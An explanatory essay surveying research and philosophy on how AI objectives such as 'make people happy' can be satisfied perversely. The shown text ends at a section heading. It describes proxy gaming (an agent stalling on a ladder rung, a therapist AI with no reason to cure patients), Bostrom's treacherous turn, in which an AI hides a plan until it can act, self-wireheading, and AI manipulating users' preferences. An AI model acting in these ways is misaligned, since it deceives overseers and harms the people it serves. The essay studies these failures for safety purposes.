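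Suppose M is 100 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers then try to encourage progress by raising the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 5. An agent that keeps completing the cycle now earns about 1.03 per step, but one that stays in the intermediate state earns 5. The optimal policy is therefore to stay there permanently, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment. With these numbers, even a reward of 1 would cause the same failure.

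Marklund and his colleagues describe the error as a mixture of a state's true reward and its value, which includes the future rewards the state leads to. They prove that even when the mixture contains only a small, fixed share of value, the agent will stop at the intermediate state if M is large enough and the goal is hard enough to revisit.

Systems that learn their objective from people's choices can easily mistake a means for an end. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning from choices can mistake the value of a state, which includes what it leads to later, for its immediate reward, because the method assumes people choose only for what they get immediately.

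They cite an experiment by other researchers on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned objective climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might first ask a patient to resist an urge for one minute, then for longer. An AI rewarded for each short success would have no incentive to ask for longer, especially since a cured patient would stop coming.

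The theorem applies only to the three-state environment. Marklund and his colleagues expect similar failures elsewhere if the real goal is hard to revisit and a less rewarding step toward it is easy to repeat. But they acknowledge that real learned objectives probably don't fit their exact definition of the error. They also note that a company would fix the therapist once it saw the problem, though another such step might then cause the same problem.

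### How much depends on the assumptions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem relies heavily on the assumption of shared resources, under which lowering an omitted attribute always frees something the robot can use. In practice, the objective may depend on the values it omits, which gives the AI some reason to protect them, but only while that dependence lasts. A recommender, for example, needs living users with money to spend, so it has some reason to keep them healthy even if its objective doesn't mention health.

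The model also holds the total supply of resources fixed, but a capable machine might increase it. In the square-root example, if the system found more than 60 extra units, utility would rise above its starting level even if all resources went to revenue. With logarithms, no increase would be enough. So a machine that creates great wealth could still leave people worse off if it destroyed something that wealth cannot replace.

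Not every loss is a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that a robot that knocks over a vase leaves its owner worse off than having no robot, but nobody would call this a catastrophe. They propose a scale with two reference values: the baseline, which is what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the "orthogonal value", which is the value of a world that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a Minecraft map filled with random blocks. If we give such a world a value of 0 in the square-root example, the fall from 12.6 to 10 is about a fifth of the way to 0. The scale separates an ordinary disappointment from the loss of most of what people have built, which a comparison with the best possible result cannot do.

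Another assumption is that the optimisation never stops. If the system in the example halted once it had taken the unused units, people would be left with 17.9, well above where they started. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a related result called Goldilocks' Law. As long as some of the default ways of acting are better than others, some combination of proxy and capability limit improves on the starting point, however little information the designers can provide about people's preferences. The theorem does not establish where to set the limit. In the example, the designers would have to notice that utility had peaked, but they cannot measure utility. Other proposals build the limit into the objective by making each extra unit worth less or by setting a target range.

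In the same paper, Marklund and his colleagues estimate how much information a fixed objective would need to contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. The amount is roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers would have to list before the agent was likely to find one it could achieve. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest this could mean terabytes multiplied by millions or billions. Their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but anyone who knows that a town hates one blackout can guess what it will think of the next. They also consider outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value and argue that the requirement would probably still be enormous, but they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

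### Changing the objective over time

All these results become less worrying if people can revise the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model so that, at regular intervals, the person sees the state of the world and can give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. These interventions are not enough by themselves, because in the worst case the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

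The paper gets better results by assuming that the robot does not waste resources. The person can then choose an objective that includes the attributes where an extra unit would help most, and update the list as the world changes. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react.

If the robot can also leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, the process reaches the best possible state. In the square-root example, suppose revenue has 70 units and the other three attributes have 10 each. The person first names revenue and diversity, and the robot does best by giving them 40 units each, which raises utility from 17.9 to 19.0. The person then pairs revenue with community wellbeing, and finally diversity with engagement quality. After these updates, every attribute has 25 units and utility is 20.

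*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI's objectives with the contracts between people that economists study. These contracts routinely fail to cover every situation. The parties sometimes plan to renegotiate when they know more, instead of trying to write a complete contract at the start.

The conditions are hard to meet. People must be able to tell which of the things they value are running short, including those they never thought to write down. The robot must also avoid affecting many things, some of them unknown. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that it must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective either. Omohundro and Bostrom expected a maximiser to protect its goal, which would violate this condition.

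Experiments with language models give some evidence about repeated updates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains one model to predict which answers people prefer, and trains another to score well on those predictions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes simulations that repeated this cycle, using a "gold-standard" model in place of people's real preferences. Each round brought the learned objective closer to the gold standard and reduced the harm from optimising it too hard. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some harm always remained.

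## How a goal of making people happy becomes a plan to alter them

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot changes the world while the person's tastes stay the same. A machine whose objective is human happiness can also change the people, because their happiness depends on how they respond to their circumstances as well as on the circumstances themselves. Williamson's humanoids change both the circumstances and the people.

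Before a machine can pursue happiness, its designers have to define happiness as something the machine can score. They might choose visible signs such as smiles, felt pleasure, what people say about their lives, or whether people get what they want. Writers on AI risk have described a drastic way to satisfy each of these measures, and each looks easier than creating a world people would enjoy.

### From smiles to satisfied preferences

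Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, considers an AI with the goal of making people smile, an example that goes back to an earlier exchange between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. The designers probably imagine it telling jokes, but good jokes are hard to think of, and the AI could get a more reliable result by paralysing everyone's facial muscles in a permanent smile. If the designers foresee this and tell it not to interfere directly with people's faces, it could instead stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Each amendment blocks one method and leaves the AI free to use the next easiest. A summary of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains that people have biases and filters, which a machine may lack, that stop them from even considering such methods.

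The designers might decide that smiles are a poor proxy and aim for the feeling itself. Bostrom's AI then implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use neuroscience to explain why this could work. According to the research they cite, pleasure is a "pleasure gloss" that small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. The taste of chocolate is therefore separate from the pleasure of tasting it, and a machine with advanced drugs or surgery might apply the gloss to any sensation. It could make every sensation as pleasant as possible, or choose one that is easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground. The neuroscience supports the idea that pleasure can be separated from its usual causes, but it does not establish that anyone could apply the gloss permanently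 or to only one chosen sensation.

A third possibility is to ask people how satisfied they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* suggests that an AI could rewire people so that they report perfect wellbeing whenever they sit in jars. It suggests that the goals of maximizing pleasure and satisfying desires could also end with people in jars. If the objective counted only people's answers, the AI could score just as well by changing what they said without making them feel content.

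Muehlhauser and Helm argue that satisfying people's preferences is still a dangerous goal for an AI, although it looks safer because hardly anyone wants to live in a jar. The AI could probably satisfy more desires by rewiring people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. One reason is that people's preferences are often incoherent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will be dissatisfied with any of the three. Another is that different people's preferences conflict, as when two candidates both want to win the same election. No amount of wealth solves either problem, but giving people new preferences would solve both. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning about an AI that fulfils our values by changing them.

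Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot predict exactly what such a machine would do. They argue that a definition of happiness can be satisfied in many ways, and that nothing in a search for the highest score favours the ways the designers had in mind.

The drastic solution may not be available at first. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the same book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and earning money. The sponsor grows happier as the AI improves. Eventually the AI becomes capable enough to make the sponsor happy by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If it thought of this before it could get away with it, it might hide the idea. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for cases where an AI cooperates while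 it is weak, then pursues its goal directly once it is strong. Anyone testing the AI early on would see it doing its job and keeping the sponsor happy.

### Replacing people, and machines that reward themselves

All these plans keep people alive, but MIRI adds that an AI might instead kill everyone and build new beings that are easier to satisfy. If the objective adds up pleasure wherever it occurs, the new beings need not resemble people. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a machine that fills its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each endlessly repeating a single experience of maximum pleasure. Bostrom calls matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible "hedonium". In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he suggests that an efficient AI would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. These scenarios assume that a computer program can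 feel pleasure, which nobody has established.

An AI that alters people still needs them, but one that plans to replace them has the same reason to get rid of them as the paperclip machine, because their land and energy could support more digital minds. Designers could prevent replacement by limiting the objective to people who are already alive and counting each death as a loss, but the AI could still alter those people. Designers would also have to be careful about how the objective combines people's happiness, because average happiness would rise if the unhappiest people died. Muehlhauser and Helm note that an AI told only to minimise human suffering could succeed by killing everyone painlessly.

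Wireheading means stimulating pleasure or reward directly, instead of through whatever normally produces it. Electrodes would do this to a person, and an AI might do it to itself. Developers train many systems with a reward signal, a number that goes up when the system does well. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to receive as much reward as possible takes control of the circuit that delivers the signal and keeps the signal at its maximum. *Superintelligence 12* compares such an AI with animals, which also act to reach pleasant internal states but usually have to do something in the outside world first. An AI with enough access to its own workings could skip that step.

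An AI that seizes its own reward signal fails differently from one that imposes happiness. If an AI's goal is to receive reward, and its designers reward it for making people happy, people's happiness is only a means to that reward, and the AI has no use for it once it controls the signal. If its goal is for people to be happy, it gains nothing by seizing the signal, because that wouldn't make anyone happier. The AI that puts electrodes in the sponsor's brain is the second kind.

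An AI that rewarded itself might still be dangerous. Bostrom expects it to take whatever resources would help it keep its reward signal high, and IEET compares it to a drug addict who puts great effort and ingenuity into getting the next fix. Muehlhauser and Helm, however, suggest in a footnote that such a system may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. They were writing about the reinforcement learning systems of 2012, and their argument would not apply to a system that did model itself.

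### Ten people and a budget of 100

Suppose ten people are each at 6 on a 10-point happiness scale, for a total of 60, and a machine with a budget of 100 chooses whatever brings the highest total. Improving their circumstances costs 10 per point, so spending the whole budget that way raises the total to 70. Altering a person directly costs 5 and raises that person to 10. The machine therefore alters all ten people, which brings the total to 100 and uses half the budget.

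All ten people have said they do not want this. Their refusal makes no difference, because the objective includes only points on the scale. Deducting points for complaints would not help if the machine counted the complaints after the operation, because by then there would be none, as with Sledge in Williamson's story.

Suppose the designers record refusals beforehand and deduct a penalty for each person whose refusal the machine overrides. If the machine has to treat everyone alike, altering all ten people scores 100 minus ten times the penalty, which is less than 70 only if the penalty is above 3 points a person. If the machine can treat people differently, the penalty has to be higher.

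| Penalty per person | Best plan if everyone gets the same treatment | Best plan if treatment can differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alter all ten (90) | Alter nine and spend 40 on the tenth (91) |
| 2.5 | Alter all ten (75) | Alter eight and spend 60 on the other two (78) |
| 3.2 | Better circumstances for all (70) | Alter eight and spend 60 on the other two (72.4) |
| 4 | Better circumstances for all (70) | Better circumstances only (70) |

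The figures in brackets are the totals after the penalty. In the right-hand column, the machine stops altering people when the penalty reaches 3.5 points. This is because altering one person adds 4 points to the total but uses 5 units of the budget, which could have added half a point by improving somebody else's circumstances.

A prohibition works whatever the numbers are. If the machine may not alter anyone who refuses, it cannot choose that plan, however easy or effective it becomes. But to set a penalty, the designers need to know how much happiness the machine could produce. If the scale had no top and alteration could take each person to 100, the total would be 1,000, and the penalty would have to exceed 93 points a person even with equal treatment.

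Alteration is attractive in this example because it is cheap. Raising one person from 6 to 10 through better circumstances costs 40, so without a penalty the machine has a reason to alter people whenever that costs less. A company that tried to operate on unwilling customers today would face lawsuits, arrests and the loss of its business, so it would do much better to improve its service. Bostrom's AI is powerful enough to ignore those consequences. A larger budget could make the machine safer, though, if the scale has a maximum. With 400, it could bring everyone to 10 through better circumstances, and even the smallest penalty for altering people would make it choose that method.

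The designers also have to define what they are prohibiting. MIRI makes this point about telling an AI not to harm people. If harm means pain, the AI could rewire people not to feel pain, and if harm means frustrated desires, it could rewire their desires. A ban on overriding refusals fails in a similar way if the machine can talk people out of refusing. Suppose persuading a person takes 1 unit of resources. The machine could use 10 units to obtain ten consents and 50 to alter everyone, and reach the full 100 without overriding anybody.

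### Scoring a plan by changed preferences

Persuasion is a problem for any objective based on preferences, because it changes the standard by which people judge the result. Let θ stand for everything that affects a person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods, and let R_θ(*o*) be the score that the person gives to outcome *o*. The person starts at θ₀. Plan *a* leads to outcome *o* and leaves the person at θ₁. Designers could score the plan in two ways:

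By the original preferences: R_θ₀(*o*)

By the resulting preferences: R_θ₁(*o*)

Suppose someone now rates a good life 8 and life in a jar 0, but would rate the jar 10 after being rewired. Judged by the person's original preferences, the good life wins 8 to 0, but the jar wins 10 to 8 if each outcome is judged by the preferences the person ends up with in each case. An AI that scores outcomes the second way can choose the jar without deceiving its designers or misreading its objective, because changing the person's preferences is an effective way to get a high score.

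Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Their model has a reward function for each value of a parameter θ, and an action can change θ as well as the state of the world. They say that an AI influences someone if the person's θ is likely to develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

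Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores exposure at −100. Once exposed, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further exposure at 100. An AI that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time gets running totals of −100, 0 and 100, so by the third step it has done better than if it had left him alone. If it scores every step by his final preferences, exposing him scores higher than leaving him alone even when there is only one step.

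An AI can influence people in this way without brain surgery. In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. By then she approves of what the assistant did, though the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified.

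Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people with two possible sets of preferences. They assume that the AI can cause an irreversible change from the first set to the second, that its actions have predictable effects, and that it scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. If the long-run average score after the change exceeds the best average possible without it by some fixed margin, an AI that plans far enough ahead scores highest by making the change. For example, suppose that the ten people's happiness now counts once a day, and that altering them causes distress that subtracts 3,000 points at the start. Afterwards they score 100 points a day instead of 70, so the extra 30 points a day make up for the distress in 100 days.

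Stopping the AI from planning that far ahead removes some kinds of influence, because the AI has no time to carry them out or benefit from them, but it encourages others. A recommender that considers only the next click will offer clickbait, which gets attention now but makes users distrust later recommendations. An AI that planned further ahead would take the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

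### Which preferences should count

The paper compares eight objectives, most of which differ in whose judgement they use.

| Objective | How the AI scores a plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
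| Initial reward | By the preferences the person starts with | It can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people to develop better ones |
| Constrained real-time reward | By preferences at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | By present preferences, one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
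| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which set that is |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

Using people's initial preferences could protect the ten people, who would give alteration a low score, but it would also protect preferences that they might be better off losing. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages these patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one and win him back if he loses interest.

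Following people's initial preferences protects them best from imposed happiness, but an AI with this objective can still alter people and make them unhappy. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, so the AI motivates him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

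ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, requires a plan to be unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name). This means that the plan must have an expected total score at least as high as inaction's by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that it cannot improve by one set of preferences without making it worse by another. In the ten-person example, altering the people fails this test because, as they are now, they would prefer that the machine did nothing. Better circumstances pass, provided that the people would not come to resent them if their preferences were altered.

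For Bob, the only plan that passes ParetoUD is to do nothing, which seems right. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a story with exactly the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. If the story is about piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would want the AI to go ahead, but ParetoUD still requires it to do nothing. To tell education from manipulation, an AI would need information beyond the scores, such as whether it had told the truth or whether the person could have stopped at any time.

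These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they do not show how often it would fail with real people. The AI in the model also already knows how people's preferences work and change, which real systems would have to learn. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their case, since the difficulty remains even when the AI has complete information. A more serious omission is that people in the model cannot directly rate a change to their own preferences. Somebody who refuses to let a machine rewire them may object to the rewiring itself, whatever it would make them enjoy. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such judgements to the model. Designers would still have to choose between a person's judgement before the change and their judgement after it, because a machine that can make people love the jar can presumably also make them approve of having been changed.

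Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. Parents and teachers do this even though they influence children a great deal. But they work slowly, in view of other adults, and with methods that often fail, so a child who really hates the piano can usually give it up.

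## Whether imposed happiness would be a failure

Almost everyone would agree that an AI that fills the universe with paperclips has failed, because no established theory of value holds that paperclips are good in themselves. A universe full of blissful minds is harder to dismiss. Some philosophers believe that happiness is the only thing that makes a life go well. If they also believe that we should create as much happiness as possible, they have to rank such a universe close to the best possible outcome.

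The humanoids' plan is an alignment failure by definition, because people did not want it, but an unwanted result can still be good. People who think this result would be bad usually object that life in the imposed state would not be good, that somebody imposed it without consent, and that nobody can undo it. A person can accept one of these objections while rejecting another.

### Three theories of wellbeing

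Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, a division that Derek Parfit made standard in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. A hedonist can value a Nobel Prize, but only for the pleasure it brings. Preference theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, even if they never find out. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people regardless of how they feel or what they want. Their lists usually include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and often pleasure.

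If Sledge's contentment after his surgery is real and lasts, a hedonist has to say that his life is now going well, and probably better than when he was a guilty fugitive. An objective-list theorist would count the pleasure as good for him, but would weigh it against the loss of his knowledge and his work.

A preference theorist has to choose between the preferences Sledge had before the operation and the ones he has now, the same choice that divided Carroll and colleagues' objectives. Some preference theorists count only what a person would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. That probably favours Sledge's earlier preferences, since he knew exactly what the humanoids were. But even an informed preference can be odd. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, if somebody wants to spend their life in a simulation, a standard preference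 theory implies that they would be better off there.

### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is about such a simulation. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulated their brains so that they would think and feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They could choose their experiences from a large library and come out every two years to choose more, but while inside they would believe the events were really happening. Anyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay out to look after other people.

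Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the machine's tank is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. And the machine would confine us to a world made by people, with no contact with any deeper reality.

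He then imagined further machines to supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn us into any sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would make any difference to the world that we would have made ourselves. He was most disturbed that all these machines would live our lives for us. This is close to what happens to Underhill, who sees his surroundings as they are but has nothing left to do in them.

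Nozick concluded that something matters to us in addition to experience, but he did not dismiss happiness. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he allowed that a limited spell in the machine might be acceptable. He also asked whether we would want our children to have very satisfying lives that depended on deceptions they would never detect, with friends who secretly laughed at their work and a partner who was having affairs. He held that we desire contact with reality because it matters, and that its importance does not come only from our desire.

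People choose to enter the 1974 machine and get regular chances to leave, so anyone who still objects to it must be objecting to the life inside. The machine therefore tests only the first of the three complaints about imposed happiness.

### Asking people whether they would plug in

Even if most people would refuse, that does not directly show that contact with reality is valuable. The argument is an inference to the best explanation. People care about contact with reality, and the best explanation is that it is worth having. Another good explanation for their refusal would weaken the argument.

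De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, proposed an explanation for why people refuse Nozick's machine. He asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger at the door telling them that, because of a mix-up, their whole life so far has been a computer program. They can unplug or stay. One group learned nothing about their real life, a second learned that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of the first group, 13% of the second and 50% of the third chose reality. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. If the same bias explains why people refuse Nozick's machine, their refusal is no evidence that they value reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that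 people may be avoiding risk.

De Brigard's design reverses the bias without removing it, because the machine becomes the status quo. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to balance the two options. His students read about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, with nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris must choose one permanently, and will forget having chosen. The students were asked which choice would be best for him.

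In this story, the machine offers Boris far more pleasure, so someone who values both pleasure and reality might still recommend it. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked American adults about a permanent place in a machine of their own. He told some of them that all their family and friends had already accepted places in separate machines.

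| Survey | Choice | People asked | Share favouring the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's original machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, real life in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, real life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | about 80 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal happiness | 81 | 10% |
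| Weijers | Enter permanently | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers | Enter permanently, family and friends gone | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard's groups were so small that the gap between 54% and 50% is a single student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only his 13% figure, which comes from the prison version, where avoiding prison gave people a strong reason to stay besides habit. The Monaco result is more puzzling because half chose to stay. Someone who cared only about reality would leave the machine, and so would someone who cared only about pleasure, if life as a millionaire was more pleasant.

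Status quo bias could explain this, but so could attachment to other people. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew if they unplugged. In the 2018 surveys, support for the machine rose by 26 percentage points when reality no longer contained family and friends, which gives his objection some support.

In Weijers's own figures, status quo bias also plays a smaller role than the debate suggests. Support rose by about 40 points between Nozick's scenario and the Boris story. Weijers attributes 16 of these to removing irrelevant features, 12 to choosing on behalf of a stranger and 12 to splitting Boris's past between the two lives. The split reduces status quo bias, and choosing for a stranger may weaken it too, but that still leaves the 16 points from removing irrelevant features. About a third of the people who rejected Nozick's original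 machine gave reasons that ignored its terms, such as a fear that it would break down.

When Rowland asked people to choose between a real life and an equally happy simulated one, 73 of 81 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed because nobody could answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist should. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a more troublesome objection. They think such comparisons mix up what is good for a person with what is morally admirable, since only a real life can help others.

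The surveys undermine the quick argument that nearly everyone would refuse the machine and so hedonism must be false, but they give hedonism little support. Most answers fit a view that Rowland calls "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism", on which reality is good for us in itself but a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. For example, someone who treats contact with reality as worth 3 points on a 10-point happiness scale would choose a real life at 6 over a simulated one at 8, but not over one at 10. This view offers little protection against a machine that can produce any amount of pleasure.

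Many forms of imposed happiness would not involve a simulation. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would accept the machine, while 53% would accept a pill. A pill can change how people feel about the world without replacing the world, and the humanoids' surgery is more like the pill than the tank. Nozick's point about reality has less force here, although one might still object that the feelings no longer suit the facts. Sledge, for example, is calm about the humanoids because he cannot remember why he feared them.

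### The case for engineered happiness

Hedonists can also explain why other values seem so important. Friends, knowledge and achievement usually make people happy, and people who care about them for their own sake often end up happier than people who chase pleasure directly. So we would expect to be strongly attached to these things even if pleasure were the only thing good in itself. The attachment remains when the experience machine offers pleasure without them.

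Given this explanation, a hedonist need not treat these attachments as foolish. The explanation does not prove hedonism, though, because people would have the same attachments if friendship were good in itself.

The philosopher David Pearce makes a more practical case in *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*. He wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, and thinks two misleading images put people off the idea. One is soma, the drug that keeps the population docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The other is the laboratory rat with an electrode in its brain, which may press a lever up to 10,000 times an hour for another pulse.

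Pearce proposes "gradients" of wellbeing instead. Suppose a person's mood now ranges from −5 on the worst days to 5 on the best, and genetic engineering raises the whole range by 10, so that it runs from 5 to 15. Bad news would still feel worse than good news, and the person would still have a reason to prevent it, but even the worst day would feel as good as the best day does now. Pearce adds that drugs acting on the dopamine system tend to increase exploration, willpower and the range of things an animal finds rewarding. He therefore expects a happier future to be more varied, with people who are more active and perhaps kinder.

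However, *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay sympathetic to permanent happiness, warns that stimulants can narrow people's interests to a few rewarding activities, and that people on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. It proposes combining several kinds of wellbeing and finding ways to protect people's other motives, but acknowledges that some of the necessary safeguards do not yet exist. The two accounts are compatible if the result depends on the dose and the method, which it may well do. Pearce's claim requires only that lasting happiness need not mean passivity, and he has shown this.

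But a pleasure maximiser would have no reason to choose Pearce's version. If it could hold everyone's mood at 15, it would score higher than if moods varied between 5 and 15. It would not need to provide variety to prevent boredom, because Pearce reports that direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres never becomes tedious. To get Pearce's future, designers would have to value variety and activity separately from pleasure, or show that these raise total pleasure.

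### The complexity of value

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are numerous and do not reduce to any single one. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), he argued that leaving out one value can spoil a future that contains all the rest. For example, a mind with nearly all of our values but no dislike of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

Neuroscience supports part of this. Kent Berridge and other researchers have found that wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain systems. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but show no more signs of enjoying it than normal mice do. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, still find chocolate milk as pleasant as before. Rats deprived of salt for the first time wanted intense doses of it, which they had only ever found unpleasant.

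These findings count against psychological hedonism, the claim that people desire only pleasure. They do not refute hedonism about wellbeing, since people can want things that do them no good. A smoker may crave a cigarette but hate smoking it, and few would say the craving makes the cigarette good for him.

The argument is more persuasive as advice to designers. An AI that gives people only pleasure will fail to give them much of what they want, whichever theory of wellbeing is correct. A designer who is 80% confident in hedonism also has some reason to preserve knowledge and friendship in case hedonism is false, particularly if doing so reduces pleasure only slightly. But Yudkowsky's example depends on a judgement that the endlessly repeated experience would be worth little. Most people share that judgement, though a committed hedonist would object that nobody suffers from the repetition.

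### Happiness without consent

Even if the hedonist is right and the altered people are better off, the humanoids may still have wronged them. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. He allowed one sort of interference. If a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

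Philosophers call this soft paternalism, since it protects people from choices that are not fully their own. Hard paternalism overrides a choice even when the person understands it. A humanoid that stopped Underhill's car because the brakes had failed would be doing what Mill allowed. The humanoids go much further and forbid driving even to people who know the risks well.

Mill was a hedonist who objected to imposed benefits. He thought pleasure was the only thing desirable as an end, though he ranked some pleasures above others. He argued that people usually know their own circumstances best, and that when society interferes in purely personal matters, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place. A modern hedonist could also object that people would be afraid while waiting for their operations.

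These reasons grow weaker as the machine improves. A superintelligence might predict people's happiness better than they could, and it could operate before they had time to worry. A hedonist who also believes that everyone should maximise happiness would then find it hard to object. But hedonism is only a theory of what is good for a person, so a hedonist can also believe that people have a right to refuse. For example, a surgeon who removes a competent patient's appendix against his will may save the patient's life but also wrong him.

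Consent does not settle every case, because Pearce's plan relies largely on changing genes before birth, and nobody consents to the genes they are born with. Pearce also asks what right anyone has to force others to suffer once distress is optional. That is a good argument for letting adults have such treatment if they want it, but it does not justify treating those who refuse.

### Approval after the event

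The humanoids could reply that everyone approves of the operation afterwards. Work on adaptive preferences gives a reason to distrust this approval. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People may likewise stop wanting what they cannot have. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have lived for years with hunger or subordination may learn to desire little and report satisfaction, so a satisfaction survey can conceal how badly they are living.

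Sledge's contentment is even weaker evidence than the fox's, because the humanoids deliberately produced it in the man whose opposition threatened them. He also cannot reconsider it in light of how it came about, because the surgery removed his memory of what he used to want.

A hedonist can accept most of this. Hungry people who say they are satisfied may still feel hungry, tired and ill, in which case the survey is a poor measure of their happiness. But if Sledge really feels wonderful, where the feeling came from does not make it less pleasant. So adaptive preferences are a serious problem for theories based on what people want or say, but a smaller one for hedonism, which is based on what they feel.

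The idea is also open to abuse. A humanoid might argue that Underhill enjoys running a business only because he grew up in a world where he had to earn a living, and that this justifies ignoring his objections. But nearly all preferences depend partly on circumstances, so if that were enough to disqualify them, almost no refusal would count.

### When nobody can undo it

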